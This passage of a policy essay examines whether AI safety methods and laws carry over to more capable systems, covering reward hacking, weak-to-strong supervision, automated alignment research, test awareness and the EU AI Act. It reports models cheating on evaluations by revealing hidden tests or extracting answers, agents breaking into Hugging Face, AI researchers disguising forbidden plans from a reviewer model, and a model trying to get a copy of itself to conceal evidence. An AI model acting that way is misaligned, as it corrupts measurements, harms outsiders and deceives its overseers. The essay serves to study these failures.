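Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tie their safety measures to particular dangerous capabilities rather than to AGI. Each has a framework that sets levels for capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and AI research. A developer might set one level at the point where a model can help someone with little training make a known pathogen. It then commits to testing new models for that ability and adding safeguards when one reaches the level.

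These levels avoid the problem of uneven abilities, since a model can be at a high level for cyberattacks and a low one for biology without anyone having to decide whether it is generally intelligent. They are also useful because a company that knows its model can write attack software knows roughly what it has to guard. A limit on the computing power used in training, such as the EU's, is easier to check, but Sarma and colleagues call such measures crude because the same amount of computing can produce quite different abilities.

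The problem of measurement remains, however, and developers now face it in every field. Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both tests of security skills. A company that based its cyber level on ExploitBench would conclude that the model had reached the top level, while one that used ExploitGym might think it was still far below that. The choice of harness can matter as much here as it does with games. Levels for individual dangers also miss harms that nobody has listed and harms, such as the loss of privacy, that build up gradually from uses that each look harmless.

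Separate levels are still an improvement because they make the disputes smaller, and evidence can settle more of them. Two experts who disagree about what intelligence is may well agree on whether a program broke into a particular network.

The level for AI research differs from the others because a model that could do most of this research might quickly raise every other ability. It could move from a low level in biology to a high one before anyone had tested it again. This makes the level for AI research a better candidate than AGI for a line that matters across many problems at once. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to do more than half of AI research. That figure would be hard to measure, and companies might not want to reveal it. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor want warning of this development, as does *AI 2027*, although they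 disagree about whether it is coming.

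## Whether technical methods carry over to more capable systems

Researchers can test directly whether a technical method carries over by applying it to successive generations of AI systems and noting where it stops working. Two ideas from safety research now have about ten years of such history: a training method that commercial developers adopted, and the warning about reward hacking.

### Training from human feedback

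A year after setting out his argument about prosaic AGI, Christiano published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) with Dario Amodei and four others. People watched pairs of short clips of a program playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and chose the clip in which it did better. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The first program then learned by reinforcement to get high scores from the reward model, so nobody had to write a formula for good performance. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

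Developers later used the same steps on language models. People compare two answers to a user's request instead of two clips, and the reward model learns which answer they would prefer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. The method thus carried over from simulated robots to far more capable systems that do quite different work, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about familiar techniques.

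Reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked so far because people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Anyone can see that a simulated robot has fallen over, and most people can see that an assistant has ignored their question. Burns and colleagues give the example of a much more capable assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so the method's commercial success is no evidence that it would work in that case.

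### Reward hacking, from prediction to measurement

The textbook example of reward hacking was an imaginary vacuum cleaner, but language models do it in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how reward hacking went from a theoretical curiosity to a systemic risk. It attributes this partly to large models' ability to reason about how people evaluate them.

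In June 2026, reward hacking spoiled a measurement of a leading model's capabilities. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was estimating the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the testers treated these attempts.

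| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None; far beyond what the tasks can measure |

A made-up example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the testers discard those attempts and 60% if it counts as success. The model succeeds more than half the time only in the last case, so only then is its estimated horizon longer than a day.

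METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. The tasks worked well as a measure while models mostly tried to solve them, but became less useful when a model got better at finding another way to pass. Such behaviour can also harm outsiders, as when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

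It is not clear that more capable models always cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two Claude models also solved more of the tasks than GPT-4o, which cheated occasionally. However, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that on five sets of tests, cheating generally increased from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out. The paper calls this trend a description rather than a property of the models, because the rates also depend on which loopholes each task leaves open.

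*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. It planted loopholes in 21 text-based games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it would cheat in another. A developer whose model scores zero on one test of reward hacking therefore learns fairly little about how it would score on a different test.

Closing a loophole may not stop a model from looking for others. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested coding models on hard programming problems after researchers removed the easy ways to find the answer. Nearly every model still looked for it. Some searched the project's history for the published solution, some recovered deleted data from the version-control system's storage, and some searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program. They did this most on the hardest problems. The researchers think the models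 learned the habit from training environments where the answer was available. They did not test OpenAI's models, whose software was incompatible with theirs.

If models learn to cheat on coding tasks through training, the habit might affect more than coding. To test this, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheats, for instance by skipping a test or writing the expected answer into the program, and compared it with a version trained on honest code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The cheating model did substantially worse on three further tests of behaviour. It gave no misaligned answers on the researchers' main test, although a feature inside the network that they associated with toxic characters was more active than in the honest version. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a narrower effect, in which models that had learned to cheat on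 a simple training task also cheated on standard programming problems, though less often on the harder ones.

Reward hacking affects the most capable systems a decade after safety researchers warned about it. Researchers can recognise and count cases of it, but they haven't found a remedy that works everywhere.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Raters may one day have to supervise systems whose work they can't judge. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so Burns and colleagues, who were at OpenAI, ran a substitute in which a weak model supervises a strong one. They began by fine-tuning a small model on correct answers to a task, which made it a mediocre supervisor. This model then labelled new examples, with mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to find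 out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. The student has made up half of the difference. A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as the perfectly supervised model, 0 that it does no better than its supervisor, and a negative figure that it does worse than its supervisor.

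A large model trained by a mediocre supervisor may outperform that supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text. For example, it may already be able to classify sentences as positive or negative more accurately than its supervisor, and need the labels only to identify the task. Burns and colleagues tested this idea on three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family whose training computing power differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

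| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 0.5 when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 with the weakest supervisors to over 0.4 across small gaps | Higher, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and hardly ever over 0.2 | Up by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

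On the language questions, the student did better when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. When the gap between the two models was widest, this raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On the chess puzzles, it helped to supervise in stages, with the small model supervising a slightly larger one, which then supervised a still larger one. Neither method worked on every task. Supervision in stages brought only small gains on the language questions and none on the preference task.

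The effect of greater capability also varied by task. Larger students made up more of the gap on language questions but less of it on chess puzzles. The bottom row of the table matters most for the history of human feedback because it covers predicting people's preferences, which is the job of a reward model. Developers rely on this method for their assistants, and it did worst in this experiment. Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

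"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also explains why its results might be too optimistic. A superhuman system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to repeat human mistakes instead of giving its own best answer. With ordinary fine-tuning, the paper's students (stronger models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels) copied some of the supervisor's mistakes on every kind of task and at every size. Larger students copied fewer of them, but a superhuman system might find human mistakes easier to copy. The students' training data also included a great deal of human writing about the tasks, but nobody will have written down what only a superhuman system knows. Finally, the students had no reason to mislead their supervisor, so the experiment does not address the argument that a more capable system might do so strategically.

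### Unfamiliar material and better use of weak supervisors

Later studies have found further limits and remedies. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image classifiers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the gap in capability between supervisor and student widened. This suggests that people may struggle to supervise systems far more capable than they are.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the weak supervisor has to label unfamiliar material. People who supervise advanced AI will often have to judge such material, and they may make mistakes, just as a radiologist used to one machine may misread scans from another. In the experiment, a weak model trained on ordinary photographs labeled corrupted ones, and a stronger student model learned from those labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of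 corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor. Using several weak supervisors helped. The student first learned only from examples on which they all agreed, then learned how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which that was.

It may also help to ask less of a weak supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model commented on an answer instead of grading it. People can often point out a gap in an argument they could not have written themselves, and a comment can be useful even if it doesn't correctly judge the whole answer. The strong model then learned to do as well without the comments as it had with them, and it improved over successive rounds of training.

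The student's earlier training matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Llama model gained much from scarce or unreliable feedback only if it had first trained on reasoning written out in full, not just on final answers. Researchers found all of these remedies by experimenting on existing models, but they have needed a new one for nearly every new difficulty.

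### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems have begun to look for such remedies. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising the PGR for a pair of small models. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

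The methods did not transfer equally well to new tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the AI researchers had worked on. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the successful ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and gained half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. But they also found that the AI researchers' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

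A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten failures for which public tests exist, including deception, flattery of the user, invented facts and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days proposing training methods for a small open model, trying them out and reading one another's results. A method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on every one of several tests. The human researchers then checked the best methods on larger models and on a test that the copies of Claude had never seen. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke another into misbehaving.

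For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on the hidden test, and the methods chosen for further checks also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the AI researchers worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This suggests that a remedy lasts longer if its inventor has to satisfy several measures of the same failure.

Anthropic reports that, for deception, AI systems acting as researchers closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the AI because the 28 human participants had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

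The claim that the methods largely preserved the models' other abilities also needs some qualification. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The check for lost abilities used so few questions that it could miss a drop of about 11 points.

In one experiment, a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It could do this only by writing training examples. Its best set had about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta had used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released.

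However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its student. They score 156 and 158 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a difference of less than two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve the same Petri score that the researchers used to judge the result, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can help to align its immediate successor on failures that people already know how to measure. If each generation can do this for the next, people might never have to directly supervise a system far more capable than they are, although a failure that one generation's tests missed could pass to every later generation.

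The AI researchers also cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an AI researcher ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of the tests into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI model that reviewed their proposals. None of these cases became a method that the study reports. In the April study, one AI researcher noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the result.

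These studies partly support Christiano's expectation that AI systems would speed up alignment research before they became most dangerous. But AI systems doing this research can only improve what someone has already found a way to score. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too rare or minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test for them, yet may become dangerous in later models. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, so each trial would take far longer than the half-hour of training in this study.

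### Tests that a model can recognise

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which people put a model in a situation and see what it does. Such tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

A hypothetical model misbehaves 5% of the time in ordinary use and in tests it mistakes for ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. Testers would observe a misbehaviour rate of 5% multiplied by the share of tests the model fails to recognise.

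| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour that testers observe | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 60 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 74 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 598 |

The model is no safer in the bottom row than in the top row, but its measured misbehaviour has fallen by nine tenths. A developer who had introduced a new kind of safety training in the meantime would naturally credit the training for the fall. A laboratory that ran 100 tests would almost certainly catch the misbehaviour in the top row but probably miss it in the bottom row.

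Testers could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test. In the bottom row, they would divide 0.5% by the 10% of tests that went unrecognised and get the true 5%. But they would have to estimate the recognition rate, and a model may recognise a test without showing any sign of it. If they estimated the rate at 50% when it was really 90%, they would get 1% instead of 5%. A model's written reasoning might show such signs, but it may become less informative as models improve.

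METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Incidents that OpenAI reported to METR gave some grounds for this concern, including attempts by Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. The reasoning is sound, but a model that really had become safer would produce the same test results, so developers would need another kind of evidence to tell whether a model is safer or only better at avoiding detection.

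Tests can also miss a failure simply because they leave out the situation in which it occurs. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents that its models had caused in 2026, it found that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which suggests that the earlier tests had left out the relevant situation. Developers can correct such a gap once they know about it, but adding more tests helps much less if the model recognises them.

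Other evidence depends less on fooling the model. Developers can monitor what it does in real work, as OpenAI did with the incidents it shared with METR. They can also examine the network's internals, where OpenAI's researchers found a difference in the cheating version of GPT-4o that their main test of its answers had missed. And they can reject any training data that makes the model more likely to recognise a test, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiment with Opus 4.8.

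### How the methods compare so far

The table sorts the methods by what has happened as AI systems became more capable, or as the gap between supervisor and student grew.

| Outcome | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improved or held up | Human feedback on work that people can judge | Spread from simple games to commercial assistants |
| Improved or held up | Weak supervision on language questions | Larger students made up more of the gap |
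| Improved or held up | Automated research on failures with good tests | Its methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger |
| Weakened | Weak supervision on chess puzzles and images | The student made up less of the gap as it widened |
| Weakened | Measuring capability by success on set tasks | Cheating left METR without a robust estimate for Sol |
| Not yet tested | Human supervision of work that nobody can judge | No such system is available to supervise |
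| Not yet tested | Automated research on problems without a score | The studies chose failures that tests can measure |
| Not yet tested | Any of these methods on a system that hides its aims well | The AI researchers made little effort to avoid detection |

It is unclear whether behavioural safety tests will carry over to more capable systems. They still catch many problems. The illustration shows how they could become less effective without anyone noticing, but not how far this has already happened.

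Greater capability helps a method when its users can reliably tell success from failure. A stronger student model then learns more from poor labels, and a stronger automated researcher finds better remedies. If the measure of success is flawed, a more capable system is better at exploiting the flaw. Methods for checking results may therefore matter more for advanced AI than any particular training technique, and Gauthier's worry about a change of technology should also apply less to them.

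Researchers can reduce the number of untested cases without waiting for superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models, to test whether human mistakes affect a strong model in the same way as a weak model's mistakes do. It is harder to tell whether a model has become safer or only better at avoiding detection. METR thinks outside testers can't settle this by examining a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR some internal information but kept the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on it.

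## Whether laws and institutions carry over

OpenAI could reserve a right to block METR's conclusions because METR had access only by agreement. A law can give inspectors access that a developer cannot withdraw. But legislators write laws with existing AI in mind, and years may pass before anyone can enforce them. Several governments have already had to apply institutions made for one generation of AI to the next. The largest case is the European Union's AI Act.

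### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of the AI products it was concerned about did one job each, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the draft as a set of prohibitions plus a system of conformity assessment adapted from EU product safety law. In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer shows that a product meets the rules before selling it. The maker of a recruitment program would check its training data, test its accuracy, document how it works, make sure a person can oversee it, and then declare that it complies.

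In the final Act, the duties still depend on what a system is for. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure, and most other AI is classed as minimal risk.

The European Commission expected AI to change. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal calls AI a "fast evolving family of technologies", and the draft allowed the Commission to add new uses to the high-risk list within the areas already on it. But the draft made no provision for systems without a particular use. A language model can write a poem, screen a job application or explain how to attack a server, and the company that trained it may not know which of these a customer intends. Most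 duties under the draft would have fallen on whoever turned the model into a recruitment tool, but only the original developer could examine the training data or test the model for dangerous abilities before release.

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, while the bill was still before the EU's two legislative bodies. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The Council's text had a section on general-purpose AI, Parliament's had duties for "foundation models", and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It requires every developer of such a model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers whose models pose a "systemic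 risk" must also evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

| Part of the Act | First official text | Enforceable from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | April 2021 | December 2027 | About 6½ years |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | April 2021 | August 2028 | Over 7 years |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | December 2022 | August 2026 | Under 4 years |

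The Digital Omnibus, a regulation in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, so the rules that the Commission designed first will apply last. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up national authorities. Manufacturers cannot show that a product qualifies until someone decides what "accurate enough" means for uses as different as recruitment, lifts and insurance pricing. The chapter on general-purpose models needed fewer organisations. One office in Brussels supervises the developers, and experts drafted the chapter's code of practice in under a year.

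The delay also leaves a gap in coverage beyond 2027. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years.

### Whether the 2021 draft helped

The draft probably saved time. The Act took three years and three months from proposal to entry into force in August 2024. If the Commission had proposed a new law on general-purpose models in June 2023 and it had moved at the same pace, it would have entered into force in September 2026, with enforcement later. Instead, negotiators added a chapter to a bill that already had fines, definitions and a plan for supervisory authorities. The comparison is rough because a shorter bill on models alone might have passed more quickly.

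The draft also hindered regulators by leaving them with a law that has two structures, one organised by use and one by model. If a start-up builds a tool for hospitals on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the model. Neither might cover a failure that results from combining the two. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the newer chapter covers "models" rather than "systems" or AI in general. That distinction has become more awkward because the software around a model can change what the model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same test illustrated.

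The early start seems to have been worthwhile on balance. The product-safety categories did not fit general-purpose models, but lawmakers could use the legislative process and the penalties for them almost unchanged.

### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Negotiators needed a way to identify models that pose a systemic risk. The Act refers to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This was the most concrete of several ways to classify a model as a systemic risk. By July 2024, a developer had officially reported one model above the threshold, and outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4.

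The advantage of such a number is that a developer can work it out before training begins. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Using 17 trillion pieces instead raises the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The second model would hardly be more dangerous than the first, but its developer has several more duties.

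That kind of arbitrariness is tolerable, as it is with speed limits. A more serious problem is that a fixed threshold corresponds to different levels of ability in different years. If better methods halved the number of operations needed for a given ability every year, a developer in 2026 could match a 10²⁵-operation model from 2023 with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. The Act would automatically cover the 2023 model but not the equally capable 2026 model.

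*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* examines a further problem that arises because progress may no longer come mainly from the first, very large stage of training. If a model becomes more capable by reasoning longer each time someone uses it, the count of training operations hardly changes. The AI Office would then have to rely on evaluations or on individual decisions by the Commission. The paper raises the questions of whether the Office would have to evaluate every general-purpose model and how it would divide its scarce resources.

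The Act does let the Commission designate individual models below the threshold because of their capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this to ESM3, a model that works with proteins instead of ordinary text and took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. The harder condition is that a model must first count as general-purpose, which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It is debatable whether a protein model meets this. Transformative AI that was not general could therefore remain outside this chapter of the Act, however much computing power it used.

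The Commission can also amend the threshold without a new law. This power, and the power to designate a model below the threshold, could remain useful even if the current number is soon out of date.

### Inspectors and their first letters

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

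The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first letters to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some letters, the Office asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. If the replies are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

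EU competition officials were sending "simple requests for information" long before anyone trained a language model, and the Commission has a similar power over online platforms under the Digital Services Act. On 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images began to apply, the Commission used that power to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they kept such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Adding a prohibition to an existing law is much quicker than writing a new one. Legislators added this ban through the Digital Omnibus, and it took effect little more than four months after that law entered into force.

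In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This is a concern about much more capable AI, and officials could pursue it with a general power to demand information, without first amending the Act.

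Checking developers' answers is the weak point. According to Uuk, an open letter from several civil society groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The objection is persuasive, because a fine for a misleading reply deters developers only if someone can detect the deception. With 36 people, the evaluation unit could not closely examine many models at once.

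The staff and advisers are already somewhat familiar with longer-term questions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns belonged together, chairs the Act's scientific panel. Uuk reports that in November the AI Office briefed another advisory body on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. That body also considered AI agents as a subject for future work. Few people would have expected a law about recruitment programs and medical devices to lead to such an agenda, and this gives some support to Aguirre's expectation that institutions for AGI would grow out of existing ones.

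### The British and American institutes

The UK and the United States began with the most advanced models, whatever people might use them for. In November 2023 both governments announced AI safety institutes to study these models. The British institute grew out of a task force from earlier that year, and the American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with long experience of measurement.

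Neither needed a new legal category when models improved. AISI's staff could move from asking models questions to watching them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated network because the institute's purpose covered both.

The British and American AI safety institutes changed for political reasons. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Both organisations kept the task of testing frontier models, so their expertise carried over from one government policy to another as well as from one generation of models to the next. The British government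 also applied the usual division between near-term and long-term issues within a public institution by leaving bias to others.

The institutes started with no legal power to demand access to models, so they depend on agreements with developers. The EU, by contrast, has strong legal powers but a small evaluation unit.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order as an effort to promote innovation, reduce burdensome regulation and strengthen information systems against attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. Their approval is useful while they want to cooperate, but it gives little evidence of how they would act if an examination threatened to delay a profitable release.

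### State laws on frontier developers and on decisions

Some American states have written laws for the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 applies from January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which avoids part of the difficulty with the EU's threshold. A state department must also review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

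New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois requires safety audits, and new Californian laws from October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. An audit requirement can remain useful for a long time because auditors can change their tests as models change, but its value depends on the quality of those tests.

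SB 53 also took two attempts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later, and it took effect about two years after SB 1047 was introduced. Two years is fast compared with EU lawmaking but slow compared with the pace of AI developers.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. After two years of argument, legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 9 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The replacement dropped several requirements, including the duty of care, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessment (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). Companies that had already prepared impact assessments had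 therefore done so for a requirement that no longer existed. The replacement is due to apply from January 2027, but a federal court order may delay its enforcement.

The new law covers technology that materially influences a decision about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. If a landlord's software gives an applicant a low score and the landlord rejects the applicant, the landlord has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

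Colorado's new AI law should still apply to tenancy decisions as AI advances, because its duties depend on the kind of decision being made. A landlord would have the same duties after replacing a simple scoring formula with a system far more capable than any today. But the law would have little effect if that system broke into a bank's computers, since that isn't a decision about someone's tenancy. The law also largely excludes general-purpose language models. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), they are outside its scope if nobody configures or markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way.

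The right to human review may not carry over as well to advanced AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a trained reviewer who has authority to overrule the software, looks at the original evidence and does not simply accept the software's output. A reviewer can do this when the question is whether an applicant earns enough to pay the rent. But if a system weighed thousands of pieces of evidence in a way no person could follow, the reviewer couldn't check its output, just as the human raters can't judge a million lines of code. Applicants would still have a legal right to review, but it would protect them less.

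Colorado's attorney general's office will gain some experience with AI from writing regulations, handling complaints and interpreting technical documentation, whatever happens to these rules. That experience may help later officials, but a law about decisions doesn't give them access to frontier models before release or reports of models trying to escape a developer's control. SB 53 covers such incidents and risks more directly, so it would need fewer changes to deal with much more capable AI.

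### Promises by companies and the White House accord

Companies can adapt or weaken their own rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy in which it pledged to pause the development of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for the model's capabilities. The third version, from February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

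The change kept some measures, such as regular risk reports, but dropped the commitment that would have hurt the developer most when competition was closest. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and may not make the world safer if a rival continues. A law that applied to every competitor would remove much of the reason to drop such a commitment, which is an argument for turning promises into legal duties before competition intensifies.

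SB 53 does this only in part. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a developer weakens its commitments, but the law doesn't prevent the developer from doing so. The law was already in force when Anthropic removed its pledge.

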